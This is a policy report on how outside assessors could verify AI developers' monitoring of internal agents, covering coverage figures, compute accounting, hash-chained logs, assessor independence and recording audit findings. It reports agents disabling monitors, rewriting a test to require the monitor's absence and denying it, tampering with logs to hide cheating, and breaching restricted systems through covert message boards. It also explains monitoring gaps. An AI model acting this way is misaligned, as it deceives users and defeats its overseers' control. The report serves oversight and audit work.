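METR and Redwood Research made the first outside estimate of coverage when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that about 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, counting only models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, adds that this estimate was for traffic through the Responses API, which software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models. For internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 99.2 per cent. OpenAI could truthfully have announced only the Codex figure, and many readers would have assumed it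 applied to all its agents.

The lower estimate is also very uncertain. The reviewers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but could only narrow the share of that traffic that was not eligible to between 6 and 25 per cent. Traffic can also be eligible for monitoring without being monitored. CNA reports that the reviewers found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents, and an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions. As Soni and Mehraj point out, these findings describe the system on or before 21 July, so they provide a baseline for the August goal but cannot show whether OpenAI has reached it.

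At the end of October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a larger system. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system covers every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also covers all internal Codex traffic, and "most workloads" for models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. This would be a big improvement on July, but it would still leave out some workloads, and the August goal had no minimum capability.

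The word "monitored" also covers different amounts of scrutiny. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that lightweight classifiers screen some traffic for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. A second model then reviews whatever the classifiers flag, plus a random 5 per cent of the rest. Codex traffic and the most advanced training runs go straight to the second model. If the classifiers miss a harmful item, there is only a one in 20 chance that the second model will read it. An assessor should still ask to see what the second model found in the random 5 per cent, because those findings are evidence of how much the classifiers miss.

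Agents can also create workloads themselves. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has seen several cases in which an agent that was still being monitored launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. In one case, an agent copying a system for running models removed the monitor and replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. When the user asked, the agent denied removing the monitor. A rule that staff must register their workloads will do little about workloads that agents launch.

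OpenAI plans to require a "monitoring safety case", an argument that monitoring is adequate, for every category of workload, and to automatically terminate any workload that falls short. This would be a much stronger safeguard than a register, because an overlooked workload would stop instead of running unmonitored. It would work only if the terminating software could detect every workload, including any that fit no category.

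To judge whether OpenAI has met its August goal, an assessor would need several things:

- a full quarter of request records from the services that run its models, taken from a team that does not operate the monitors
- the rule for deciding whether a model is "connected to tools"
- a list of which layers of monitoring read each workload, and when they were out of action
- the workloads that "most" leaves out, with the reason for each
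- fresh tests of the flaws that METR and Redwood found, since OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production safeguards but the reviewers have not checked.

The assessor could examine all of this in confidence and publish only the totals and the reasons for the exceptions. OpenAI is also building a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company. Such a tool needs its own list of evaluations, which the assessor could compare with the monitoring team's list.

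### What compute accounting can find

Compute accounting means explaining how a company used all its chips. The assessor establishes how many chips the company controls, using purchase records, data-centre inventories and cloud bills, and multiplies that number by the hours in the period to get the total chip-hours available. The assessor then assigns those chip-hours to training, customer service, agent workloads, maintenance and idle time, and checks how many remain unaccounted for.

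Compute accounting is much better at ruling out a large hidden training run than at finding every agent. Suppose the invented developer has 10,000 chips, which gives it 22.08 million chip-hours in the quarter, and the assessor can explain 98 per cent of them. A secret training run on 5,000 chips for 30 days would take 3.6 million chip-hours, or 16 per cent of the total, so it could not fit in the unexplained 2 per cent. But that 2 per cent is enough to run 25 agent workloads, each using eight chips continuously for the whole quarter, or many more smaller ones.

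Some agents use no chips of their own because they send requests to a model that many teams share. Chip records would show that the model service was busy but not who was using it. The service's request records are a better source for these agents, provided nobody can reach the model without an individual credential. METR and Redwood's estimate was also a share of traffic. The choice of unit can change the result, since a few workloads may generate most of the requests.

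A developer that rents its chips could already provide basic evidence of coverage from its bills, access records and scheduling logs. One that owns its data centres has no supplier's bill to check against, so the assessor would have to rely more on inventories, site visits and perhaps electricity use. Checks that could withstand deliberate deception belong to the upper assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues describe.

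### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

All these comparisons depend on logs that a person or, at an AI developer, an agent could alter. OpenAI found that the models involved in the Hugging Face incident had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs during earlier work to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately saw. However, Diario TI reports that the agents in the July incident later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Administrators can often change files on the machines they control.

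A tamper-evident log makes such changes visible. For each entry, the logging software calculates a hash, a short code that works as a fingerprint of the data. Every entry includes the hash of the one before it, so if someone edits or deletes an entry from August, the hashes no longer match from that point on. An intruder with full control could recalculate the whole chain, so the company must regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside the intruder's reach, such as internal audit or the outside assessor. The company can do this without revealing what the log contains.

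The technique is well established and practical to use now. It proves only that nobody has changed the log since the software wrote it, not that the original log was accurate or that every workload wrote to it.

### Matching the audited model to the deployed one

Hashes also help show that the model an assessor tested is the one in use. The assessor calculates a hash of the file containing the model's weights, and the developer does the same for the file on its live service. If the hashes match, the files are identical. If they differ, the developer may only have compressed the model to run it more cheaply, as developers often do, but the assessor then needs to test the compressed version.

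Evidence of coverage has to show more than matching weights, because the surrounding software can greatly change a model's behaviour. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how readily a model would attack infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could be more than a hundred times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions than with the simpler set-up used to evaluate research models. An assessor who tested the product could have recorded the right hash and reported good behaviour, yet badly misled readers about how the same model behaves in a research evaluation. The fingerprint should therefore also cover the instructions, tools, permissions, filters and monitor settings, which would help the assessor detect configuration drift.

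A matching file on a server does not prove that the server uses it to answer requests. The assessor can send the same questions to the audited copy and the live service and compare the answers. A model's answers usually vary, so this takes many questions and a statistical test, and it might miss a small change. Some chips can produce a signed statement of what software they loaded. Checking these statements across a company would provide stronger evidence, but it requires suitable hardware everywhere and trust in the manufacturer. For now, hashes and spot checks by an assessor with access to the live servers are realistic, and they should catch carelessness more reliably than determined fraud.

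### A claim with limits and a date

Nobody can prove that a list is complete. Tests of a model's behaviour have similar limits, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains where each of its three approaches (fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits) falls short. Without complete proof, an assessor can still give more than a bare "97 per cent" by stating what the evidence covers, how large the remaining gap might be and when the conclusion stops applying.

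For the invented developer, the assessor could report that from 1 July to 30 September the monitor read 970 of the 1,150 agent workloads found in the compute records. Of the other 180, the developer had approved 30 as exceptions, which the report would list, and nobody had registered the remaining 150. Access records suggest that about 60 more workloads existed, so coverage was probably between 80 and 84 per cent. The assessor did not examine agents on partners' hardware. A director could act on this report even though some workloads are unaccounted for.

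METR did something similar in its pilot report on agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report gave its assessment window, 16 February to 16 March 2026, so a reader in December would know that the assessment predated GPT-6 Astra. It also said that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

If a conclusion gives only a past date, readers must still decide how long it remains useful. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. A new model, a new platform or a change to the alert threshold could each make the conclusion about the monitor lapse early.

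The assessor can base the claim's expiry date on how fast the company changes. Suppose the developer connects all of the estimated 1,210 workloads to the monitor and wants to claim at least 98 per cent coverage. It adds 50 workloads a month, and staff fail to register or monitor 10 of each month's 50. After t months, the unmonitored share is 10t / (1,210 + 50t), which passes 2 per cent after about 2.7 months, so the claim should expire in just under 12 weeks. In an annual report, it would be out of date for about nine months of the year unless software repeated the reconciliation between reports.

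## Who chooses, pays and edits the assessor

Suppose a developer's safety team has told the board that its monitor reads 97 per cent of agent workloads, but an outside assessor reports that the true figure is between 80 and 84 per cent. The assessor has done the job properly, but the developer may never hire it again. Developers currently choose their own assessors and set most of the terms. Field evidence on how much this distorts assessors' findings comes from factories in western India. The terms that AI developers offered in autumn 2026 show which parts of the problem they were willing to address.

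### Five ways to influence an assessor

A company can choose and pay the assessor, limit what the assessor sees, edit the report and decide whether to invite the assessor back. A company that gives up one of these powers still has the others.

Letting a developer choose its assessor can produce a misleading result even if every candidate is honest. Suppose five firms use different methods, and each has a 20 per cent chance of passing an inadequate monitor. A developer that picks one at random will get a wrong pass one time in five. If the developer can sound out all five before it signs a contract, the chance that at least one would pass the monitor is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

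An assessor's fee matters mostly because the developer might hire the assessor again. If an assessor earns $450,000 a year for an AAL-1 audit, the middle of the range Brundage and colleagues estimate, and hopes to keep the client for five more years, a harsh report puts $2.25 million at risk. With so few frontier developers, the assessor would struggle to replace the client. OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on the result of an assessment, and Illinois will ban fees that depend on the result. These rules protect this year's fee, but a developer can still hire a different assessor next year.

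A company can shape a report on its AI systems by controlling what the assessors see. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the access METR and Redwood Research had when they looked into the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May and the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The researchers could ask for data but could not search for it themselves. On their first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. On the third they received 1,196 more, some of them duplicates, from a search designed to find every agent that had used the main message board.

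### The same pressures inside the company

Internal auditors face versions of all five. Somebody hires them, pays them, grants them access, comments on their drafts and decides whether they keep their jobs. The board's control over the chief audit executive's job deals with the most obvious threat, but it protects the rest of the team less. A machine-learning engineer who joins internal audit for two years may want to return to a research group afterwards, and the head of that group may hold the audit against them.

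Pay is a particular difficulty at a company whose shares are rising quickly. If an auditor holds shares worth $2 million, reporting a finding that delays a release and cuts their value by 10 per cent would cost the auditor $200,000. An outside firm can forbid its staff to own shares in a client, but a developer's employees often receive shares as part of their pay. The board could pay internal auditors entirely in cash, set their bonuses itself, and require its approval before anyone dismisses or demotes them. It could also ask for the auditors' first draft alongside the final report, to see what management persuaded them to change.

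An internal auditor has more to lose from a bad relationship with the developer than an outside assessor with several clients does. But a developer can drop an outside assessor without giving a reason, whereas it has to explain to the board why it is dismissing a chief audit executive.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit each year. The factories chose and paid their own auditors, who measured pollution and sent the readings to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test what would happen if the factories no longer chose or paid their auditors.

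The two-year experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the others under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose its own. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements properly. Independent technical staff then remeasured the same pollutants at a random selection of plants. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched these re-checks.

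Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter from chimneys, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did.

Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and these auditors reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. This is strong evidence that incentives caused most of the false reporting, since an auditor who lacked skill or equipment would have made the same mistakes at all the plants.

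Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest relative to the usual differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had good reason to, because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its utilities, and it tended to save these penalties for the worst offenders.

The experiment tested random assignment, the central pool and the re-checks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. A government that copied only the central pool could not count on the same result, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee and nobody checking the work might invent the readings instead of taking them.

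### What an AI scheme could copy

The central pool would be the easiest arrangement for an AI scheme to copy. Developers would pay into a fund, and an independent body would pay assessors from it at published rates. That body could also assign assessors at random from an approved list, although the list would be short. If four organisations were qualified to audit a monitor and two of them had recently advised the developer, the draw would be between the other two. Assessors would also need security clearance in advance, since a developer could reasonably object to letting someone unvetted inspect its model weights.

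Re-checks would work well for facts that leave records. A second team could recount the workloads in the compute records for July to September and see whether it also got 1,150. It could also read the same 59 alerts and compare its judgements with the first assessor's. The team could do this months later if the developer preserved the records.

The method is poorly suited to broad judgements. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and an instrument to measure it. No instrument can measure whether the risk of sabotage is "very low", and two careful, honest assessors might disagree about it. Paying assessors for agreeing with the second team could then teach them to guess that team's answer. Pay should therefore depend on accuracy only for claims that can be checked, such as coverage, uptime and whether the tested model matched the one in use.

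Two other features of the Indian experiment would be hard to reproduce. It compared 233 plants under new rules with 240 under old ones, but there are only about a dozen frontier AI developers, so any effect would be difficult to measure. The plants also cut pollution under a regulator that could shut them down. More truthful reports about AI controls might change little if nobody had the power to act on them.

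### From approval to redaction

Even a well-paid assessor chosen at random can do little for the public if the developer decides what the assessor may publish. Under contract extracts that OpenAI published in November 2025, assessors had to submit any publication for written approval, which OpenAI said it used to check confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contracts also treated an unreleased model's outputs, and an assessor's work based on that model, as confidential. Releasing the model would remove much of this restriction, but a company may keep a model for its own staff and never release it. Another extract lifted confidentiality from some information after two years, but not from trade secrets.

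A company that can leave an assessment can hide a bad result without editing the report. METR allowed developers in its early 2026 pilot to withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. Suppose five companies join such a pilot and the one with the weakest monitoring drops out. The published report would describe the other four accurately, but readers would not know that a fifth had left.

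For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues could state whether the redactions mattered, and they marked one about how the main model had been trained and used. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR took no payment for this work, but according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry shaped their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting. Both stood by their findings.

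The terms for the review of OpenAI's monitoring system that summer were more restrictive in one respect. Soni and Mehraj write that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers who can see a redaction know to be cautious, but readers who don't know about it can't tell whether the reviewers found no problem or a finding was removed.

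### What Reuters reported in October

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". Reuters then reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking strict control as of 5 October. By 8 October, according to one of Reuters' sources, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

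Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators new to the work. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The review of its monitoring system had not followed that practice, because the reviewers could not disclose redactions independently.

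Reuters also saw one existing contract, which barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies ask most of their suppliers to sign something similar. But a detail about how a model works can be both a trade secret and the main reason to think the model is dangerous. Developers may sincerely fear losing secrets to rivals, but the same clause would still let them block publication of an embarrassing finding.

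Some of the people who commented have a stake in the outcome. Marc Warner, who told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical, runs Faculty, an Accenture business that Anthropic had chosen as an evaluator. Rumman Chowdhury, who warned that developers could use access as leverage, leads Humane Intelligence, a company that works on AI evaluation. Their points may be right, but both could gain business if outside assessment spreads on terms that evaluators like. Evaluators wrote a public letter to ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation, and more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed it.

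### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 15 October, Anthropic announced terms for METR that went much further than its earlier arrangements. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed.

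METR is so far the only evaluator on those terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new evaluator, but a first-tier evaluator then writes its first report while hoping to move up a tier. Anthropic was also working with Faculty and was in talks with Hugging Face.

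Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR much as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. That could matter more than the laptops, because an assessor with access to every file may never open the one about the research cluster unless an engineer mentions it.

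METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The first two exclusions are normal. Architecture, the internal design of a model, is a harder case because it can affect whether anyone can follow the model's reasoning, which a monitor must do to work from written reasoning. Without access to the architecture, METR could still test how well the monitor works, but it might be unable to explain why a new model's reasoning had become harder to follow.

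Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners inside large banks, though a bank cannot ask those examiners to leave. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents. In the same article, John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, welcomed the deal as rare and hoped it would become standard. Both men work in an industry that sells security reviews, but Krell's arithmetic is still hard to fault. If each of the six can examine one system thoroughly in a month, they could cover 72 in a year, while the invented developer in this report has more than 1,000 agent workloads.

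On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. The new terms will face a more telling test when METR wants to publish something Anthropic would much prefer to keep private.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said the company told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked intellectual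 property. He denied leaking any in a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI disputes their account. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' public letter described. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

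The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had set their messages with the outside researcher to disappear. Korbak told the newspaper that the company had objected to his use of "unsanctioned channels". The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had also been warning colleagues that new model designs could make AI systems harder to understand.

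The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Disappearing messages could be a way to hide a leak or an ordinary precaution on an app where many people use them. A company may dismiss someone for disclosing a trade secret even if that person has also raised awkward safety concerns. But the effect of the dismissals on an assessment doesn't depend entirely on the reason for them. An engineer who knows about the research cluster and has seen a colleague dismissed after talking to METR may decide to answer only what METR asks. The dismissed researchers say this has already begun to happen, though nobody has measured it.

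A developer could reduce the problem by writing down what staff may tell an assessor, through which channels, and who decides in doubtful cases. It could let assessors interview staff without a manager present, as METR proposed that month. It could also let someone outside management, such as the chief audit executive, review any dismissal involving contact with an assessor before it takes effect.

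### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for the first phase of its own programme. It linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord. Two months earlier, Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The terms of the agreements vary a good deal, and the blogger thezvi quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

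| Assessor | What it may examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope | Reports to follow |
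| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to find and fix faults | Selected lessons and findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, so an engineer's word that the research cluster has no monitor would not be enough. This process is slow, but it protects OpenAI from rumours. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which gives OpenAI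 a reason to answer.

Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Another of about eight weeks, with wider access, may follow in early 2027. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, so its public findings will leave out the systems that outsiders are least able to test.

Goodfire's role looks more like supplying expertise than passing judgement. According to the blogger, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire can still do useful work, but a company that might one day sell itself to the developer it examines would fail most tests of independence in financial auditing.

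METR sets its own priorities within its chosen training run and agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. None of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as the blogger also points out.

Critics focused on the assessors' access to people. Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it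 expects to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team. The magazine has its own interest in the matter because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism.

Of the five powers listed at the start of this section, OpenAI gave up a little control over editing and kept the rest. Anthropic gave METR more control over access and editing, but like OpenAI, it still chooses its evaluators and can decline to continue.

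### Who else could pay

A developer need not fund its assessor directly. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, although companies have given it access and tokens. Most of METR's funding comes from donations, which it cannot accept from employees of frontier AI companies. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of around $71 million, enough to pay for more than 100 AAL-1 audits at the highest price Brundage and colleagues estimate.

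An assessor that refuses a fee can still depend on the developer for computing. During six days at OpenAI, the METR and Redwood team used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's model over the transcripts. At that rate, an engagement of 80 working days would use more than $5 million of credits. The Hugging Face records were exceptionally large, and credits cost OpenAI less than their list price. But an assessor that could not pay for its own computing would have to ask the developer for more credits whenever the work grew.

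| Who pays | Rough cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1; $1 million or more for AAL-2 | The assessor hopes for more work |
| Donors | Whatever the assessor can raise | Money may dry up, and donors may have strong views on AI risk |
| A pool that all developers fund | About $18 million a year for twelve AAL-2 audits at an assumed $1.5 million each | Needs a body with power to collect and assign |
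| Taxpayers | Similar specialist work, on public pay scales | Hard to recruit, and open to political pressure |
| Insurers | A cost that they would recover through premiums | They care mainly about losses they would have to cover |

A common pool comes closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. Adding 10 per cent for re-checks would bring the cost to $19.8 million a year, or $1.65 million for each of twelve developers. That is about a third of 1 per cent of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold of $500 million, so the cost is a minor obstacle for large developers. Giving up the choice of assessor would probably trouble them more, and if the pool were voluntary, nothing would stop a company from leaving because it disliked its assigned assessor.

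Donations require no new law and already fund serious work. They suit investigations that no company would commission, but they are an unreliable way to fund a required annual audit. A donor who worries about AI may also prefer an assessor who finds alarming things, which is the opposite of the bias a developer's fee creates.

### Inspecting the auditors

Changing who pays the assessor would not show whether the audit was any good. Readers of a redacted report cannot judge this, because the developer has often removed the evidence that would reveal a weak audit. Someone with the right to see the unredacted file has to check it for them. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to do this, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. American listed companies still pay their own auditors, so the model is meant to control the conflict of interest without removing it.

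The Gujarat re-checks are the best evidence for such a body, although they were introduced together with the other reforms. Even light checking can deter an assessor from shading results. If inspectors repeat one in ten of an assessor's tests, chosen at random, and the assessor has shaded ten results during the year, they have a 65 per cent chance of picking at least one of those ten. If the assessor has shaded only one, the chance is 10 per cent. Inspectors should therefore also choose some tests deliberately, especially those with clean results on which a release depended.

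Inspectors could examine more than test results. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. An assessor that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, and at present each developer can do little more than ask about its security. An inspector could examine that security once on behalf of all of them. During the same visit, the inspector could check staff shareholdings, side contracts and job offers from clients, which matter in a field where assessors and developers recruit the same few people.

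The main weakness of inspecting assessors is that few people are qualified to do it. Inspectors would need to understand AI monitoring as well as the assessors do, so each one hired would leave one fewer person to carry out audits. A small inspection body could begin with the work that needs the least of this expertise, such as recalculating coverage from stored records and comparing the draft an assessor sent to a developer with the version the developer returned.

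## How findings are recorded and who owns the repair

An assessor who finds a gap has to record it in a form that somebody can act on. Suppose the assessor of the invented developer wrote only that "monitoring of research agents needs improvement". The head of research could agree, hold a training session and report the matter closed without connecting any workloads to the monitor.

### What a finding needs

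The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) define a finding as a gap between the criteria, meaning what should exist, and the condition the auditor observed. For the 150 unregistered workloads in the compute records, the criterion might be the promise in the developer's safety framework to monitor every internal agent. The condition is that these 150 were not monitored. If the developer had promised to monitor only its product engineers' agents, the assessor would have no gap to record and could say only that the promise was too narrow.

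The assessor also needs to establish why the workloads were not registered. The research cluster runs any job a user submits, whether or not it is on the register. That is a more useful explanation than staff forgetting to register jobs, because people always forget things. If the company only registered the 150 workloads, and staff went on missing ten a month, it would have another 150 unregistered workloads in 15 months.

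Assessors should record the consequence of a problem to justify the cost of repairing it, and enough evidence for a second assessor to repeat the work. They must also record which systems and dates the finding covers, because a search can easily miss relevant records, as Anthropic's did in 2026. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cyber tests. It later explained that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while collecting records for METR. These included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

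Anthropic described another failure more clearly, specifying which control failed, for how long and on how many conversations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August that the filters had not run on those chats between May 2025 and April 2026.

Finally, the assessor has to rate severity, and guidance from the Institute of Internal Auditors (2025) recommends using well-defined criteria. The share of workloads affected, 13 per cent, is a poor guide to severity. If 12 of the 150 affected workloads can reach model weights, those 12 should determine the rating, even if the other 138 only summarise public web pages. The assessor should settle the rating before discussing the cost of the repair, because a manager facing a large bill has a reason to argue that the problem is minor. If the assessor and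 the manager still disagree, the record should include both views.

### One complete record

For the invented developer, a full record opened on 12 October might look like this.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The safety framework promises a monitor on every internal agent workload |
| Condition and population | From 1 July to 30 September, 150 of the 1,150 workloads in the compute records had no register entry and no monitor; 130 of them ran on the research cluster |
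| Cause | The company's clusters accept jobs from unregistered workloads |
| Consequence | An agent could copy secret data or change a security setting without anyone receiving an alert; 12 workloads can reach model weights |
| Evidence | Raw compute records, the register, the monitor's log and the program that compared them |
| Severity | Critical, because of the 12 |
| Remediation owner | The head of research computing, by name |
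| Interim safeguard | By 14 October, stop the 12; cut the other 138 off from the internet and confidential files until a monitor reads them |
| Repair | Connect all 150 to the monitor, and make every cluster refuse unregistered workloads |
| Deadline | 30 November |
| Closure test | From 1 December to 28 February, internal audit checks every new workload and tries to launch unregistered ones |
| Remaining risk | About 60 further workloads that nobody has located, and agents on partners' hardware |
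| Who may accept that risk | The chief executive, until 31 March at the latest, with notice to the board |

The head of research computing owns the repair because that person controls what the clusters run and has a budget to change it. The safety team will do much of the work, but it can't make researchers register anything. If the record named both as owners, each could wait for the other to act.

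The repair will take seven weeks, and without an interim safeguard the 12 most dangerous workloads would run unmonitored the whole time. Stopping these workloads will annoy the researchers who use them, which gives the repair's owner a reason to finish on time.

The closure test takes longer than the repair because it has to show that the problem will not return. Before the repair, staff failed to register or monitor 10 of every 50 new workloads, or 20 per cent. Suppose the company wants 95 per cent confidence that the rate is now below 2 per cent. By the sampling formula, internal audit would need to find no failures in 149 consecutive new workloads. At 50 new workloads a month, that takes three months. Until then, the accurate status is "repaired, awaiting test".

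OpenAI's response to an outage in July 2026 shows why testing only the known fault is not enough. Its agents had been using Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages, as a message board and a route to the internet. After the agents overloaded it, responders rebuilt the service, removed exposed credentials and blocked a known way of gaining administrator rights. The new version came online early on 6 July. According to OpenAI's published timeline, agents found another route to the internet through it less than two days later and soon had a new message board.

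OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that an internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. A written finding with an owner and a severity rating might have helped, because they could have looked it up, though someone would still have had to rate it correctly.

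### Who does what

The assessor describes the gap, and management decides how to close it and pays for the work. Someone other than the repair's owner then checks the work, because the owner wants the finding closed. The board needs to see every overdue repair and every serious risk that an executive has accepted. The White House Accord gives this oversight to a board committee but sets no deadlines.

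American federal agencies have long used a similar document, the plan of action and milestones, to track security weaknesses. In 2001 the White House budget office asked agencies to list each weakness, the office responsible, the money needed, a completion date, interim milestones and the current status. Agencies could not overwrite the original completion date and had to record any delay separately. An AI developer could easily adopt this rule immediately. Its directors would then see not only that a repair is due on 30 April, but that it was first due on 30 November and then on 31 January. Naming a responsible person would improve on the federal form, because the board could call that person to a meeting to explain the state of the repair.

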